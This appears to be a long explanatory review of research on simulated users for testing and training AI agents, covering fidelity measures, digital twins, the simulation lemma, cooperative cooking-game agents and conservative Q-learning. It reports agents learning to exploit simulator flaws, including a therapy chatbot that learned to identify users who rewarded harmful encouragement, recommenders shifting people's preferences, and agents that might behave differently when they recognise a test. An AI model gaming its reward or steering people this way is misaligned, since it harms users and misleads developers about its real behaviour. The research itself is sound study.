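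The two that used real conversations were closer to people in measures such as message length and how often they accepted a recommendation. But a program that the researchers had trained to recognise simulated conversations gave all three a very low probability of being real, 0.4% on average. Even a simple program that used only words and pairs of words was right 92% of the time.

A trained program is much better than a casual reader at telling simulated shoppers from real ones. Without training, the same kind of language model was right only 57% of the time, little better than guessing. A program trained to detect the simulated shopper that was given written instructions classified almost all of the trained shopper's conversations as real. The trained shopper no longer had the obvious faults, but it still had subtler ones.

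With the bad assistant, the simulated shopper that had only written instructions stayed polite and patient. The other two, which for this test had drawn only on conversations with the good assistant, became more frustrated and rejected more suggestions, much as real people did. This is encouraging for testing new agents, which will always differ from the ones in the records. But the researchers tried only one kind of bad assistant, and shopping for clothes is a low-stakes task.

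Frustration is difficult to measure from a transcript, though. The shoppers had reported how they felt at each turn, and a language model that read their conversations was poor at guessing their answers (a correlation of about 0.17, where 1 would be perfect). Other people who read the same conversations did no better. The language model and these readers agreed with each other much more than either agreed with the shoppers. So when a language model judges that a simulated user was as frustrated as a real one, it is comparing how frustrated the two seem to a reader.

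### Ranking agents as people would

The most favourable evidence for simulated users comes from studies that use them only to compare agents. In *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), 107 people had 909 conversations with nine chatbots. They worked on mathematics problems or wrote documents such as emails and blog posts, and rated the chatbot out of 10. GPT-4o then played these people in new conversations, and another copy of GPT-4o rated the chatbots.

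The researchers divided the results into 27 groups, such as one chatbot's results on the easiest problems, and compared how people and the simulation ranked them. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order. With basic instructions, the correlation was 0.61 for mathematics and 0.55 for documents. The correlations rose to 0.77 and 0.70 when GPT-4o had a profile of each person. A simulated conversation cost about 10 cents, while one with a person cost more than five dollars.

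Part of the remaining error came from the rating rather than the simulated users. When GPT-4o rated the real conversations, its correlation with people's own ratings was 0.83 for mathematics and 0.89 for documents, so even a perfect simulated user would probably not have scored much higher.

The profiles could describe how people wrote, how they behaved in conversation, and what they knew or wanted. Copying people's writing style had little effect on the ranking of agents. For mathematics, the best profile contained only conversational habits, such as how often people asked for an explanation. Simulated users can therefore become better at ranking agents without sounding much more human.

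There are two reasons to be careful with these correlations. The nine chatbots ranged from GPT-4o to the much weaker Phi-3 models, and chatbots that differ this much are easier to rank than two versions of the same product. Dou and colleagues also took each profile from the conversation they were trying to reproduce. If someone was curt with a bad chatbot, the profile may have described them as short-tempered, and the simulated user would then have been curt with the same chatbot because of the profile rather than the chatbot's quality.

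*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, November 2026), by a different group from the one behind the User-Sim Index, tested newer models on more demanding work. The researchers started with 351 real sessions in which people worked with agents on things like web apps, games and designs. They had six simulators repeat the sessions with nine agents. They scored how well the simulators ranked the agents and matched the behaviour of real users as a group, and whether each simulated user kept the goals, requirements and character of the person it stood for.

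| Simulator | Ranking agents | Matching the group | Matching each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed profile, Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 |
| *SimulatorArena* method, GPT-5 mini | 57 | 79 | 74 |
| Detailed profile, GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 |
| Detailed profile, Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 |
| *τ²-Bench* method, GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 |
| MIMESIS-9B, a model trained to simulate users | 27 | 82 | 61 |

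Sonnet 5 was the closest to real users as a group, but the *SimulatorArena* method with the older GPT-5 mini was better at ranking agents. Of the 36 possible pairs of the nine agents, GPT-5 mini put about 30 in the correct order, compared with about 26 for Sonnet 5 and an average of 18 for guessing. The correct order is an imperfect standard because it comes from a language model's interpretation of how real users had reacted in other sessions.

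A believable simulated user can still be a poor judge. In one case, the simulated user asked for a name, description, logo and banner for a YouTube channel. One agent produced the image files, and the other gave instructions for making them with another program instead. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

The researchers also tested whether existing measures of fidelity give lower scores to flawed simulated users. They introduced ten faults, for example by telling simulated users to approve broken work, give up early or favour one agent. The measures from *SimulatorArena* detected six of the ten. The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index detected none, even though one fault was giving all the requirements at the start, a habit the index is supposed to measure.

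The group's own measures detected all ten faults, but this is less impressive because the same people chose the faults and designed the measures. Their measure of group behaviour missed simulated users who gave up early, and even tended to score them higher, because simulated users normally go on for longer than real ones. Most worryingly, none of the four older sets of measures detected favouritism, even though it changed which agents ranked highest.

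### Digital twins of particular people

A *digital twin*, in this field, is a model that answers questions as one particular person would, which is a stricter aim than matching a group. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites earlier twins, built from interviews, that scored 0.83 on a large social survey, where 1 means predicting people's answers as well as they repeated their own. A model given only facts such as age and education scored 0.74, so most of the twins' success came from what similar people have in common.

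Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, tested whether digital twins provide information about individuals beyond the group average. They used an existing dataset in which 2,058 Americans had each answered more than 500 questions, and GPT-4.1 mini had answered as each person after being given their other answers. They examined twelve psychological experiments, each comparing two versions of a question or situation.

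One experiment tested framing, the tendency of people to answer differently when the same choice is worded differently. The change in wording shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and their twins' answers by 0.94, so the twins reproduced the average effect fairly well. But among people who saw the same wording, the correlation between their answers and their twins' answers was 0.003, so the twins were almost no help in predicting who would score higher than others.

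Across the experiments, the median correlation was 0.028. The highest was 0.26, in an experiment where the twins' average effect was in the wrong direction. Even with a correlation of 0.26, adding the twins' answers would at best make the results as precise as recruiting about 7% more participants.

Most of these experiments had no obvious connection with the information the twins had about people, so Wang and colleagues also tried an easier case, attitudes to political opponents, which a person's party should help predict. They used newer models, including GPT-5.4, which were better in some respects but didn't reliably reduce the number of people a study would need. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found much the same for personality questionnaires. Models often had a low average error because they stayed close to the population average, which tells us little about anyone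 unusual.

Most of these twins were general-purpose models with a description of the person in the prompt. Training a model on the person's own records may work better, as it did for the simulated pupils in *StudentSim*.

### Which uses need which kind of fidelity

A developer choosing between two versions of a chatbot needs simulated users that rank them as people would. The simulated users can be too polite and too patient if this raises both versions' success rates equally, say by ten points, because the better version still scores higher. An error that favours one version can make the ranking wrong. This could happen if simulated users accept instructions for making an image from one version as readily as a finished image from the other.

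To estimate how often an agent will fail, or harm someone, each kind of behaviour must be as common among simulated users as among real ones. Suppose an agent fails with half of the users who write curt messages and with 10% of everyone else. If 30% of real users are curt, it will fail with 22% of real users. If only 1% of simulated users are curt, the measured failure rate will be about 10%. Running more simulated conversations would make that estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

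Simulated users most need to sound human when the agent's behaviour depends on it. A voice assistant has to cope with hesitations and accents, and a search tool with typing errors. Sounding human also matters in safety tests, since an agent that recognises a simulated user may behave differently than it would with a real one. None of the three standards is enough for a tutor that should adapt to a particular child, because the simulation has to predict that child's behaviour.

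Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. Using several simulators is cheaper than testing with people and can show that a result depends on one model. But many simulators have similar biases and can all be wrong in the same way, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it seems.

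Google Research calls it an open question how closely simulated people must match real ones to train an agent. It proposes to answer this by training shopping assistants on simulated customers and then measuring how well the assistants do with real ones.

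## What goes wrong when an agent trains against simulated people

Training an agent requires a more accurate simulator than testing one. A mistake in the simulator affects a test only when the agent happens to run into it, but during training the agent learns to exploit any mistake that earns it more reward.

Suppose a simulated pupil says it understands any explanation longer than 200 words, however bad. If the pupil is used only to test a tutoring program, and one in 50 of the program's replies is that long, this flaw hardly affects the program's score. But if the program trains on the pupil, long explanations get more reward than short ones, and each update makes them more common. Eventually almost every reply may be long, and the reward will be high whether or not a real pupil would have learned anything.

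During training, an agent can find a mistake even if only a few simulated users make it. In the therapy experiment by Williams and colleagues, the chatbot learned to identify the 2% of simulated users who rewarded harmful encouragement.

Simulated users can also leave gaps in what an agent learns. Zhou and colleagues call their overly cooperative simulated customers an "easy mode" for agents. An agent that trains with them gets almost no practice with people who answer in three words or reject a proposal without saying why.

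### How small errors build up

Suppose that in 2% of turns, a simulated user does something the real person would not have done. If these departures are independent, the chance of getting through t turns without one is 0.98ᵗ, which is 90% for 5 turns, 67% for 20 turns and 13% for 100 turns. A single departure can affect everything after it, because each reply depends on the conversation so far. If a simulated customer accepts a refund the real one would have refused, the agent spends the rest of the conversation in a situation that would not have come up with the real customer.

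The *simulation lemma*, a basic result in reinforcement learning, shows how far such errors can distort a policy's value. The value V is the total reward that the policy can expect from a given starting point, with later rewards discounted by γ. V̂ is the value of the same policy in the simulator. If the reward for each turn is between 0 and 1, then

|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²).

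Here ε_R is the largest error in the simulator's rewards, and ε_T is the largest error in its probabilities for what happens next. We measure the error in the probabilities by adding up the absolute differences between the real and simulated probability of each possible outcome. A simulated user that gives the wrong reply 2% of the time has an ε_T of 0.04, because the wrong replies are 2 percentage points too likely and the right ones are 2 points too unlikely.

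Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, replaced this with a tighter bound:

|V − V̂| ≤ 1 / (1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)).

The table shows both bounds for a simulator with perfect rewards (ε_R = 0) and ε_T = 0.04. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of turns that count towards the value. It is also the highest possible value, since each turn earns at most 1.

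| γ | Turns that count, and highest possible value | Largest error, original lemma | Largest error, tighter bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 1.8 (18% of the highest value) | 1.5 (15%) |
| 0.95 | 20 | 7.6 (38%) | 5.5 (28%) |
| 0.98 | 50 | 49 (98%) | 24.7 (49%) |
| 0.99 | 100 | 198 (198%) | 66.4 (66%) |

In the last row, the original lemma allows an error of 198 in a value that cannot exceed 100, so the bound is useless. It is this loose because the lemma adds the same error in probability at every turn, until the total exceeds 100%. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the real and simulated probabilities overlap. After t turns, the overlap is at least (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ, which with these numbers is the same 0.98ᵗ as before.

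They also prove that their bound can't be improved without further assumptions. Their proof uses an example that we can restate in terms of a tutor and a pupil. The real pupil never leaves and earns the tutor 1 point every turn. The simulated pupil has a 2% chance of quitting at each turn, after which the tutor earns nothing. The difference between the tutor's values with the two pupils is exactly the figure in the last column.

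The guarantee is weaker still when developers use the simulator for training. The simulator may overrate the trained policy and underrate the policy that would have been best with real people, so the trained policy can fall short of the best one by up to twice the bound. For 50 turns, twice the bound is 99% of the highest possible value, even though the simulated user is right 98% of the time.

These are worst cases, and a real conversation can often recover from a mistake. A simulated customer who says "thank you" too often may do the agent no harm. But the lemma also assumes that ε_T covers every situation the agent could reach. When developers compare simulated users with recorded ones, they measure the error only in situations that the records contain, and training may take the agent into others where the error is much larger.

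### Training a partner for a cooking game

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) tested how much an agent gains from training with even a crude model of people. The experiments used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two players control chefs in a small kitchen. At each step, a chef can move in one of four directions, stand still, or use whatever is in front of them. To make and serve a soup, the players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps, put the soup in a dish and take it to the serving area. Each soup served earns both players 20 points, and a game lasts 400 steps.

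Each of the five kitchens is difficult in a different way. In one, the players work in separate areas and neither can make a soup alone. In another, they walk around a ring and block each other if they go in opposite directions.

The researchers trained one kind of agent by self-play, with copies of itself as partners, much as AlphaZero learned chess. They trained a second kind in a small population of agents that played with one another. They trained a third kind with a model of human play, which they made by behaviour cloning from recordings of pairs of people playing together. They had about 16 recordings per kitchen and used half of them for this model.

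Self-play is riskier in a cooperative game than in chess. A chess program that expects a perfect opponent does better than expected when the opponent makes a mistake. But if an agent expects the same perfection from a partner, it may choose a plan that fails unless the partner does the right thing. In one example, the agent picks an option worth 8 points if both players do their part, but the person makes a different choice and they get only 1.

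The self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves and much worse with a second model of human play, which the researchers had fitted to the other half of the recordings. The researchers then had 60 people each play in all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored highest in three kitchens and did about as well as the better of the other two agents in the remaining two. Across all five kitchens, it scored significantly higher than both the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the agent from the population (p < 0.01).

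This advantage was smaller than in simulation, and it depended partly on which games the researchers counted. They left out 41 games because the recording was broken or the person was uncooperative, for example by repeatedly getting in the agent's way. When they included the uncooperative players, the advantage over self-play fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

The researchers suggest that self-play agents did better with real people than with the human model because people adapt. In the smallest kitchen, the self-play agents always took the same route to deliver a soup, even when their partner was in the way. People noticed this and moved aside, but the model did not learn during a game. An agent that trains with such a model therefore never learns to make use of a partner who adapts.

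In some cases, the self-play agent's habits were harder to work around. In a kitchen with two pots, it used only one, and would stand waiting for soup from that pot while its human partner was filling the other. The agent that had trained with the human model used both pots.

A separate experiment shows how badly an agent can do if it relies too heavily on a model of its partner. The researchers wrote a program that planned a nearly optimal sequence of moves for a given partner, and it did well when it had an exact model of that partner. They also had two models of human play, both built from recordings of people in the same kitchens. When the program planned with one model and then played with the other, the two players often got stuck in a loop and scored little or nothing for the rest of the game. Part of the problem was that the researchers had removed all randomness from the players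 to make planning feasible, so nothing could break the loop.

### Varied partners and realistic partners

Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their result. The human model was more erratic than a self-play partner, so the agent may have benefited from the variety in the model's behavior rather than from its resemblance to people. They thought this unlikely, but later work made it more plausible.

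Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained an agent with a varied set of partners and no human recordings. They trained 32 agents separately by self-play, which gave the agents different habits. They saved an untrained, a half-trained and a fully trained version of each to represent different levels of skill. They then trained a new agent with all 96 versions as partners.

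In games with 114 people, this agent delivered more soups than one that had trained with a model of human play, and people preferred it as a partner. In tests with a simulated human player, an agent trained without the less skilled partners delivered 4.7 soups per game, compared with 10.6 for one trained with them.

In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a different order when 80 people played in two difficult kitchens. One kitchen was from the 2019 study. The other was new, and players there could make onion or tomato soup and could ruin a dish by adding the wrong ingredient.

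| Partners in training | Average score with people, 2019 kitchen | Average score with people, new kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play agents at three levels of skill (2021 method) | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| One model of human play (2019 method) | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| A population rewarded for variety | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| A generator of many partners, adjusted to human recordings | 91.1 | 93.1 |

The 2019 method beat the 2021 method in both kitchens. The earlier result may have differed partly because Strouse and colleagues had only five recordings of people per kitchen and used half of them to fit the model their agent trained with.

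The last row shows Liang and colleagues' method. They trained a neural network on games between simulated players to generate new partners with different styles, then used a small number of human recordings to make these partners more like people. This method gave the highest scores, although in the new kitchen its lead over the 2019 method was not statistically significant.

A single model of human play is also too narrow. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared each player's share of the onions and deliveries in games played by such models and in games played by people, and found that the models covered only part of the human range.

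Testing an agent with another model of the same kind can miss the resulting weakness. The 2019 method did about as well as Liang and colleagues' method when the partner was a simulated human player, but with people in the 2019 kitchen it scored 53.5 and theirs scored 91.1. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the 2019 agent having learned to exploit its model of human play, which also worked in the simulated test because that test used a similar model.

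### Behaviour that nobody has tried

Records of human behaviour show how people responded to past policies, but training an agent requires predicting how they would respond to new ones. A model fitted to lessons in which the tutor always gave a hint after a wrong answer may accurately predict what pupils do after a hint. If a new tutor instead says nothing for a minute, the model still produces a response, but no recorded lesson shows whether that response is right.

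The problem grows during training. The simulated user may be accurate at first, when the agent still behaves much like the one in the records. But as training changes the agent, the agent takes conversations into situations the records don't cover. If the simulated user responds too favourably there, training pushes the agent further in that direction.

Recommender systems raise a harder version of the problem, because they can change what people want. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more content exists for them. Training a recommender for long-term engagement therefore rewards it for moving people towards those tastes. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposed that developers predict such changes before releasing a new recommender.

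Their method starts with records of which items people saw and which they chose. A neural network learns to estimate each person's current preferences from their history, and it is trained on how well those estimates predict the person's next choice. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers have it offer a list to a simulated person. They then simulate the person's choice, add it to the history and repeat the process. Because each prediction relies on earlier simulated choices, errors can build up here too.

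The researchers also needed a way to decide which changes were worrying. They compared each person's preferences under the recommender with those the same person would have developed if they had seen items at random, which stands in for having no recommender. The penalty is

D = Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · nₜ],

where xₜ is the item chosen at step t, uₜ is the person's preferences under the recommender and nₜ is the preferences they would have had without it. Each product is how much someone with those preferences would value the item. Suppose a recommender has given someone a taste for celebrity gossip. They now value a gossip video at 0.9, but without the recommender they would have valued it at 0.3. That video adds 0.6 to the penalty. The same formula would also penalise a recommender that taught someone to love opera, and the researchers accept that it will flag some harmless changes.

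In their experiments, a recommender trained for long-term engagement drove users' preferences towards a single point, and one that considered only the next choice did so to a lesser degree. On their measure of safety, the long-term recommender scored 35% worse than the short-term one, which scored 40% worse than a recommender they trained with the penalty.

All the users in these experiments were simulated, and their preferences changed according to a rule the researchers took from earlier work. The network learned to predict these changes almost as well as if it had known the rule. This is a useful check of the method, but it does not show that real people's preferences follow such a rule. The network also has to predict how users would respond to recommenders that are missing from its records. Carroll and colleagues are hopeful that this will work if the records come from many different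 recommenders, as they often would at a large company.

Developers can reduce the problem by starting each simulation partway through a real conversation and simulating only the next few turns. Errors then have less time to build up, but the agent may not learn to do things that help later, such as asking a question before it starts writing. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) discusses this trade-off. It also suggests releasing the trained agent from time to time, recording how people respond and refitting the simulator. This directly fills the gaps in the records, but it exposes people to behaviour that nobody has tried on them before.

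### Agents that also did better with real people

Training on simulated users can work despite these problems. The restaurant system that Schatzmann and colleagues described in 2007 learned from a simulated caller with hand-written rules and then did well with real people. Its task was narrow, and success was easy to define. In an open-ended task such as writing an essay together, a simulated user can be wrong in many more ways.

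Developers usually reward a chatbot for its next reply alone, which can encourage it to answer at once even if it has misunderstood the request. *CollabLLM* (2025) has a simulated user continue the conversation after each possible reply, and bases the reward on how well the conversation goes from there. If someone asks for a speech, a chatbot that first asks who the audience is seems less helpful in that turn, but it may write a better speech that needs fewer corrections.

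In a study with 201 people, this training raised users' satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%. The chatbot's interactivity, as scored by language models, improved much more, by 46.3% on average.

Suh and colleagues tested how much the choice of simulated user matters. They trained several copies of a small chatbot, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, each with a different simulated user, and kept everything else the same. One simulated user was a larger language model instructed to play a person. Another was the same larger model after further training on about 270,000 real conversations from WildChat, the collection that Naous and colleagues had used for UserLM.

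Each simulated user had a goal that was not given to the chatbot. After up to five exchanges, two other language models that were given the goal scored the conversation, and the average of their scores was the reward. The researchers then compared the trained chatbots in conversations with different simulated users, which the same two models scored from 0 to 100.

| Simulated user in the test | Chatbot before training | Trained with the role-playing model | Trained with the model fitted to real users |
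|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing model | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Model fitted to real users | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| A second model, fitted to other real conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

A developer who tested only with the role-playing model would see a 20-point improvement and no real difference between the two trained chatbots. The other two rows show the difference. The chatbot trained with the fitted model did well with every simulated user, including those it hadn't trained with.

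Next, 283 people tried the chatbots on writing tasks such as a blog post or a personal statement. At each of at least five turns, they saw replies from two chatbots side by side and chose the one they preferred, and the conversation continued from there. People preferred the chatbot trained with the role-playing model over the original in 50.6% of comparisons, no better than chance. They preferred the chatbot trained with the fitted model over the original in 58.1% of comparisons, and over the other trained chatbot in 57.3%.

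Making the role-playing model more realistic helped somewhat. In a test on 1,024 real conversations held out of training, with different language models as judges, the chatbot trained with the basic role-playing model beat the original in 55.4% of cases. This rose to 59.9% when the simulated conversations began with a real user's first message, and to 61.3% when the simulated users also had personality traits, such as impatience. The chatbot trained with the fitted model won 68.4% of the time. The test conversations also came from WildChat, which probably favours the model fitted to WildChat users, but the study with people does not have this bias.

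Training with a larger fitted model brought the chatbot significant further improvement, but training with a larger role-playing model did not. The chatbot that trained with the largest fitted model beat the original 75.0% of the time. Suh and colleagues suggest that a larger fitted model learns more from the same records, while a more capable role-playing model writes more fluently without becoming more like a person.

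The benefit also depended on the task. Training on the fitted model rather than the basic role-playing one helped most with creative writing and made no significant difference in mathematics or programming. Mathematics and programming tasks usually have a correct answer, so the result depends more on whether the chatbot can solve the problem than on how well it works with the user.

According to Suh and colleagues, *CollabLLM* also used a role-playing model, yet real people were more satisfied with the result. The two studies calculated the reward differently, so a role-playing model may be good enough with one reward and not with another. Nobody has tested this by training a chatbot with each combination of reward and simulated user, then testing all four chatbots with real people.

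## Training an agent on recorded human interactions

An agent can also learn from records without a simulated user. It can copy what people did, or use the recorded rewards to work out which of their actions are worth repeating.

### Behaviour cloning

Carroll and colleagues used behaviour cloning to model human players for their cooking agent to train with. The same method can produce the agent itself. A model receives each recorded situation and learns to give a high probability to whatever the person did next. Behaviour cloning needs no rewards, so a developer could train a model to imitate human tutors from transcripts alone.

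A clone usually does no better than the people it copies. Suppose half the recorded lessons come from a tutor whose pupils solve 70% of their problems, and half from a tutor whose pupils solve 50%. A perfect clone behaves like each of them half the time, so its pupils solve about 60%. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved more generally in *Transcendence* that if all the experts handle the same mix of situations, a model that reproduces their combined behaviour can't earn more reward than the best of them.

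A clone can outperform the people it copies by always choosing their most common action. Suppose 40% of chess players find the best move in some position, and the other 60% make many different mistakes. A clone that picks the most common move plays the best one every time. Zhang and colleagues trained chess models on games between players below a certain rating. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500 when they nearly always chose the most likely move. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players, which the researchers link to less variety in its data.

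This only works when people make different mistakes. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) states this condition and adds that an imitator can also outperform its sources by drawing on each expert's speciality or by combining what several of them know. But if most tutors give the answer too early, an agent that copies the most common action will do the same. Hong and colleagues were interested in shared biases like this one.

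Clones also make mistakes that the people they copy did not. One wrong action can lead to a situation that is missing from the records, where the clone has nothing to copy and is likely to go wrong again. Suppose a clone makes a mistake in a fraction ε of the situations the records cover. Levine and colleagues show that over H steps, the best general guarantee on the number of mistakes grows with H²ε. For a 1% error rate and 20 steps, H²ε is 4. If experts could label the right action in each situation the clone actually reached, the guarantee would grow only with Hε, which is 0.2. But the developers would then have to let the clone interact with people to find out which situations it reaches.

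### Learning which actions paid off

Offline RL uses the recorded rewards as well as the actions. Many of its methods learn a *value function*, Q(s, a), which estimates the total reward the agent will get if it takes action a in situation s and then follows its policy. If the estimates are right, the agent only has to choose the action with the highest value.

The algorithm learns these values from single recorded steps. Each step consists of a situation s, an action a, a reward r and the next situation s′. The algorithm moves its estimate towards

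r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

which is the reward for this step plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation. It goes through the records many times, so a reward at the end of a lesson gradually raises the values of the steps that led to it.

Offline RL joins parts of different recordings in this way. For example, in one lesson a hint leads to a diagram, but the lesson earns no points. In another, a pupil who already has a diagram solves the problem and earns 1 point, so the step after the diagram is worth 1. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the hint in the first lesson is therefore worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

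*When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) analyzes when offline RL outperforms cloning. If the records come from a perfect expert and the task has no special structure, the two do equally well. If the recorded people were imperfect, a clone stays short of the best possible performance however many records it gets, because more data only makes it a better copy of them. Offline RL keeps getting closer to the best possible performance as records are added, as long as they contain the best actions often enough. It also has an advantage in long tasks where the reward comes at the end and only a few decisions matter.

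An earlier paper, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (Shin, Brown and Dragan, 2021), replaced all the rewards in standard datasets with zeros or a constant. With data from experts only, offline RL often still performed at expert level, so it was doing little more than copying the experts. With varied data, replacing the rewards made it perform much worse.

Varied data also let the agent learn behaviour that never appeared in the recordings. In one task, the recordings showed a simulated robot moving between random points on a grid. A person compared pairs of short clips and preferred those that fitted an anticlockwise circle. The researchers turned these preferences into a reward and used it in offline RL, and the robot learned to circle anticlockwise.

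### Why unfamiliar actions look too good

The value function is a neural network, so it also assigns values to actions that nobody took. These values are guesses based on similar actions. Some are too high and others too low, but the algorithm picks the action with the highest value, so it tends to choose overestimated ones.

Suppose a chatbot has ten possible replies that the records don't cover, each really worth 1 point, and its estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the highest of the ten estimates is about 2.5 points. The algorithm then uses this inflated estimate to update its estimate for the previous step, so the error spreads to earlier decisions.

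An agent in live training would try the reply, get 1 point and correct its estimate, but an agent with only records never gets this correction. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) explain in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the second agent's policy can drift towards the actions that its records cover least.

### Conservative Q-learning

Their solution, conservative Q-learning (CQL), lowers the values of actions that look good but are rare or missing in the records. In its most common form, training minimises

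α · E[ log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_rec) ] + ½ · E[ (Q(s, a_rec) − y)² ],

where E is an average over the records and a_rec is the action that the person took.

The last term measures the error in ordinary value learning. The target y is the recorded reward plus the discounted value of the next situation. The term is small when the values of recorded actions are close to their targets.

The remaining terms are the penalty, and the weight α sets its strength. The expression log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) is a smoothed maximum of the values of all possible actions, including those nobody took. Minimising it pushes every value down, and the highest values most. Subtracting Q(s, a_rec) pushes the values of recorded actions back up.

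Suppose a tutoring program's last decision in a lesson is whether to give a hint, give the answer or stay silent. The human tutors in the records gave a hint in 80% of such cases, which earned 3 points on average, and the answer in 20%, which earned 2. They never stayed silent, so the network's estimate of 4 points for silence is a guess.

| | Hint | Answer | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value before the penalty | 3.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
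| Share of the downward push | 24% | 9% | 67% |
| Share of the upward push (how often tutors did it) | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Value after one update | 3.56 | 2.11 | 3.33 |

Each action's share of the downward push is exp Q divided by the sum of exp Q over all three actions. If α times the step size is 1, the update adds each action's upward share to its Q and subtracts its downward share. A single update with this penalty switches the program from staying silent to giving a hint.

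The error term has no effect on this first update because the values of the hint and the answer already match the records. In later updates, the term keeps those values close to 3 and 2. With α = 1, the hint's value would settle at about 3.04 and the answer's at about 1.84, while the value of silence would keep falling because nothing in the records raises it.

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues proved that if α is large enough, the policy's estimated value will, with high probability, not exceed its true value. They also tested CQL on simulated robots, using a scale where 100 is expert level. In two medium-sized mazes, where the robot had to combine parts of different recorded routes, CQL scored 61 and 54, while cloning scored 0 in both. Results on human demonstrations were more mixed. In a task with a robotic hand manipulating a pen, the better version of CQL scored 56 and cloning 34, but with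 another dataset for the same task, CQL scored 40 and cloning 57.

### Twenty-five recorded cooking games

Hong and colleagues used CQL to train an agent to influence people. They asked whether the agent could get its human partner to play better in the cooking game from Carroll and colleagues' experiments, using a version with tomatoes as well as onions.

For the first experiment, the researchers recorded 25 games between pairs of people, each 1,200 steps long. In 20 of them, both players had the usual aim of delivering soups. In the other five, one player also earned a small reward for moving ingredients to the counters. The other player didn't know this and had trouble predicting what their partner would do. These five games made the records more varied.

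The researchers then changed the rewards. In one kitchen, a soup counted double if the agent's human partner delivered it, and in another, if it contained only tomatoes. They recalculated the rewards in the recorded games under the new rules, so the agent had to learn each new task from people who had been playing a different one. Someone who plays by the usual rules does badly at the new tasks, so the agent benefits from changing what its partner does.

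The researchers compared CQL with three other methods. Two were clones of the players, one trained on all the players' games and the other on only the ten highest-scoring games. The third was Fictitious Co-Play, developed by Strouse and colleagues, which needs a simulator of the game instead of human recordings.

Ten people played with the resulting agents, in 30 games of 400 steps for each combination of method and kitchen. The CQL agent scored higher than the other three agents on the original task and the new ones, with a larger lead on the new ones. That larger lead fits the theory, since the clones could only copy people who were pursuing a different goal.

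The score was also much higher in the last 100 steps than in the first 100, which Hong and colleagues interpret as improving coordination. This is weak evidence, because every game starts with empty pots, so some of the rise would occur with any partner. The comparison between agents is more convincing, though it involved only ten players.

### How the agent learned to pass a plate

In the kitchen where the partner's deliveries counted double, the agent learned to put a plate on the counter near its partner and then fetch ingredients. In one game, the partner saw the plate, dropped the onion they were carrying and served the soup. The researchers checked the recordings and found that nobody had deliberately used a plate this way.

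The recordings contained both halves of this behaviour, in separate examples. In one, a player picked up a plate by mistake, realised they needed onions and put the plate down on the counter. In another, a player noticed a plate nearby, abandoned what they were doing and used the plate to serve a soup.

The value function connects the two. Suppose in half of the recorded moments when a plate lay next to a player, the player picked it up and delivered a soup ten steps later. If the delivery earns 40 points, twice the usual 20, and γ is 0.99, as in the experiment, such a moment is worth 0.5 × 40 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 18 points. Putting a plate there is therefore worth about 18 points, even though it earned nothing in the game where someone did it by mistake. A clone would put plates there only about as often as the players did by mistake.

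The algorithm also has to assume that a plate the agent leaves on purpose will affect people the same way as one that was there for some other reason. That assumption held in this game. The agent's input was only 64 numbers describing the kitchen, including the agent's position relative to the nearest plate, which made it easier to match moments from different games. It is much harder to tell whether two conversations have reached the same point.

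### Inferring the partner's strategy

Some kinds of influence depend on what the partner intends to do. In their second experiment, Hong and colleagues used two kitchens in which players can block each other, and tomato soups again counted double. Standing in the partner's way helps if they are heading for the onions, but wastes time if they are already going for tomatoes.

The researchers recorded 20 games in each kitchen. One player knew about the tomato bonus, while the other knew only that they were missing some information. This encouraged the first player to try to steer the second.

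They then trained a neural network to summarise the partner's current strategy. It takes the last four states of the game and produces eight numbers, which a second network uses to predict the partner's next action. Nobody labels the strategies. The eight numbers come to represent whatever helps to predict the partner, such as a preference for onions, and training discourages abrupt changes in them from one step to the next. CQL then learns values that depend on both these numbers and the state of the kitchen.

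The resulting agent blocked the way to the onions while its partner seemed to want them, and went back to its own work when the partner turned to the tomatoes. With the same ten people, it scored higher than a clone and ordinary CQL, which both used only the current state. It also scored higher than a version of CQL that was given the same recent history but had no separate network for predicting the partner, and higher than an adaptation of an earlier method for modelling other agents.

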